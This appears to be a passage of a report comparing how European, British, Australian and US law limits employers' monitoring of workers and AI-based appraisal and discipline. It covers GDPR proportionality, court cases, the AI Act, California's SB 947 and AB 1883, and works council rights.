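Under the GDPR, an employer must choose a specific purpose before collecting personal data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible one. This rule is meant to prevent function creep. For example, a bank that has to keep an employee's messages for the financial regulator can't simply use them in the employee's appraisal as well.

The rule is only useful if someone discovers a breach. A German authority fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million because managers in Nuremberg had stored details of employees' health, time off and family problems and used them in decisions about staff. Gelman and colleagues report that the full extent of the record-keeping emerged after the files accidentally became visible on a company network drive.

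An employer also needs one of six legal grounds for using the data. Consent is one, but it is usually a poor choice. It must be freely given, and European regulators generally assume that employees can't freely refuse someone who decides their pay. Employees can also withdraw consent at any time. If three people in a team of eight withdrew their consent to meeting transcripts, the employer could hardly go on transcribing the team's meetings.

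Employers in Europe tend to justify monitoring by relying on a legal duty, on what the employment contract makes necessary, or on their "legitimate interests". Few American employees have comparable protection. California is a partial exception, because its general privacy law has fully covered the staff of larger businesses since 2023 and lets them ask for their data.

### Proportionality

An employer that relies on legitimate interests must have a lawful interest, such as sharing out work fairly. The data must be necessary for that interest, and the employees' own interests must not outweigh it. The necessity test rules out much individual tracking, because a manager who can plan staffing from a team average doesn't need each person's hours.

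The leading European case on reading messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer recorded his messages for about a week, found that he had also written to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him. The court held, by eleven votes to six, that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. It listed what national courts should examine in such cases:

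- whether the employer told the employee clearly, and in advance, that it might monitor messages
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim
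- whether there were safeguards, above all against reading content without warning

No single factor decides a case. The distinction between monitoring the content of messages and monitoring their flow matters most for newer software, because an AI system that summarizes a month of an employee's messages in three lines has to process the content of all of them, even if the manager reads only the summary.

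Courts and regulators have applied similar reasoning to other tools. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to accept evidence from a keystroke logger against a web developer, because his employer had installed it without concrete suspicion of serious wrongdoing. In 2023 France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. The authority accepted that Amazon needed data from workers' handheld scanners to run the warehouse, but not that it needed to measure pauses so precisely that workers might have to justify each one.

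The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR. In October 2023 its privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advised employers to choose the least intrusive method of monitoring, to assess the risks first, and to remember that people expect more privacy at home. It considers secret monitoring justified only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, because the company could have used cards.

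Australia may adopt a broader test. Information Age's *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Technology Sydney want federal law to require that monitoring be "fair and reasonable". Workers could then complain to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. In July 2026 the state of Victoria proposed that employers collect biometric data only if no less intrusive method would work.

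A fairness test could address problems that privacy law misses. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data protection rules and still set unreasonable targets or put people under excessive pressure. For example, an employer could lawfully collect only the number of claims each clerk finishes, and then demand twice as many.

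### Human review

The GDPR generally gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that software makes alone. Employers could once have avoided this rule by having a manager click "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. The court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. A 2025 law loosened the British version of the rule, so employers there may automate more decisions as long as employees can contest them and ask for a human to step in.

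Platform workers in the EU have stronger formal rights. Under the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. This rule would end the automatic suspensions that many freelancers reported in Eurofound's survey, but the directive does not cover ordinary office staff.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. Employers who use such systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them, keep logs, and inform employees and their representatives before using the systems. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. They don't cover simple software that doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI.

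California passed its own rule on the second attempt. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). HR Dive quotes him objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" that would have applied to even the most harmless tools.

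On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill, SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), keeps the ban on relying solely on software for discipline or dismissal. If an employer relies *primarily* on software, a human must corroborate the result using the data behind it or other information, such as the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. An employer who can't corroborate the result may not use it. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about her.

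Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have given workers the right to a copy of their last 12 months of data and to sue for damages. The final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a penalty of $500 per violation. Employers' groups still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce cited compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

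The human check and the notice don't apply to ordinary appraisals. If Marta lost her bonus because software ranked her in the bottom tenth for evening activity, SB 947 would probably not help her unless her employer presented the loss as discipline. From January 2027, separate regulations under the state's privacy law will cover some decisions on pay and promotion, but only where software replaces or nearly replaces human judgement.

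### A collective say

German works councils have the strongest collective right discussed here. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, even if it doesn't intend to use the technology for that. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The right depends on the employer's access to the data. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court declined to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the company could not see what they did there.

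French works councils can delay a monitoring system but not veto it. Employers with at least 50 staff must consult the council before deciding to introduce a means of monitoring. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools that it had begun to roll out before the consultation was over.

Aloisi and De Stefano consider consultation too weak if employees hear about a system only shortly before the employer installs it, when nobody will redesign it. They want unions to bargain over whether an employer introduces a system at all. In Australia, New South Wales introduced legislation in late 2025 that would let unions investigate digital work systems, as Information Age reports. California's SB 947 lets unions and employers waive the law through a collective agreement if the agreement provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

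### Outright bans

Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Where the ban applies, employees don't have to show that the monitoring is disproportionate. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't apply to software that guesses a worker's mood from typed messages, although the GDPR still does.

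California's version may be wider. AB 1883, signed on the same day as SB 947, bans AI surveillance tools that infer an employee's emotional state or collect data from the nervous system. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) does not limit the ban on inferring emotions to biometric data, and it counts tools that collect communications as surveillance tools, so on a plain reading the ban covers sentiment analysis of emails. The law has an exception for safety and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). An earlier draft would also have banned inferences about workers' protected activities and inferences drawn from the way they walk, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

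The European Commission plans to present a wider law, the Quality Jobs Act, on 15 December 2026. A leaked draft would ban algorithms from firing workers, outlaw emotion tracking, and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, according to Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* that the draft would bar employers from using AI on brain data to assess workers' cognitive abilities, though governments could allow fatigue monitoring in high-risk jobs. The text may still change before the Commission adopts it. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it, so it will not take effect soon.

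### AI summaries for appraisal in Frankfurt and New York

For the table, suppose Marta's employer has a Frankfurt office with a works council and a New York office with no union. It wants AI to summarise everything each employee says in meetings and writes in messages, and to give managers the summaries before the annual appraisal.

| | Frankfurt | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The data, the purpose, who sees the summaries and how long they last | A general written warning, acknowledged by new staff and posted |
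| Justification | Appraisal must need these data, and no milder method may be adequate | None required by the notice law |
| Risk assessment | In writing, before the system starts | No general duty |
| Agreement | The works council, or a conciliation board in its place | None |
| Recording a meeting | In practice, permission from everyone present | Permission from one participant |
| Human decision | A manager must really decide | No general duty |
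| Employee's access | A copy of her data, and correction of errors | No general right |

In Frankfurt, the plan would probably fail as it stands. A manager can appraise Marta from her forecasts, their agreed goals and a conversation, so it is hard to argue that he needs all her messages. The summaries would also include remarks about illness or union membership, for which the GDPR has stricter rules, and what she was told by customers and colleagues, who have rights too.

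A narrower plan would have a better chance. The software might summarise only project meetings, leave out chats and one-to-one conversations, and show Marta each summary first so she can correct it. The employer could delete the summaries after the appraisal, and the manager would write his own assessment. From December 2027, the high-risk duties in the AI Act would probably also apply. An employer that turns an ordinary meeting assistant into an appraisal tool may take on duties that normally fall on the software's maker.

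In New York, the employer could go ahead with the original plan after giving notice. It would still have to obey discrimination law, and federal labour law restricts spying on employees who are organising a union. If a colleague joined a meeting from California, where everyone in a confidential conversation must agree to a recording, the employer could no longer safely rely on one participant's permission to record.

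New York City also requires employers to have certain automated tools audited for bias before using them to decide on promotions. The rule concerns tools that produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, and California's SB 947 uses almost the same words. A page of prose about what Marta said in meetings may not count. If it doesn't, an employer could avoid these rules by asking the software for a description instead of a grade, though the description might influence her manager just as much.

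### Whether legal protection changes trust or stress

Stronger rights do not necessarily make employees more trusting or less stressed. Works councils did not clearly reduce negative reactions to monitoring in Siegel and colleagues' survey, where the councils were real, or in Wolff and colleagues' experiment, where participants imagined them.

Aloisi and De Stefano report that in an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers about new technology preserved its productivity gains and improved job quality. They mention the experiment in support of collective bargaining, but consultation is a weaker right, and better job quality is not the same as more trust in management.

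These studies also can't measure the effect of national law. If German law protects workers as well as Siegel and colleagues suspected, it would benefit employees at every workplace in their survey, with or without a council, so comparing those workplaces wouldn't show its effect. A better test would follow employees in California and a similar state, starting before the new laws take effect in 2027.
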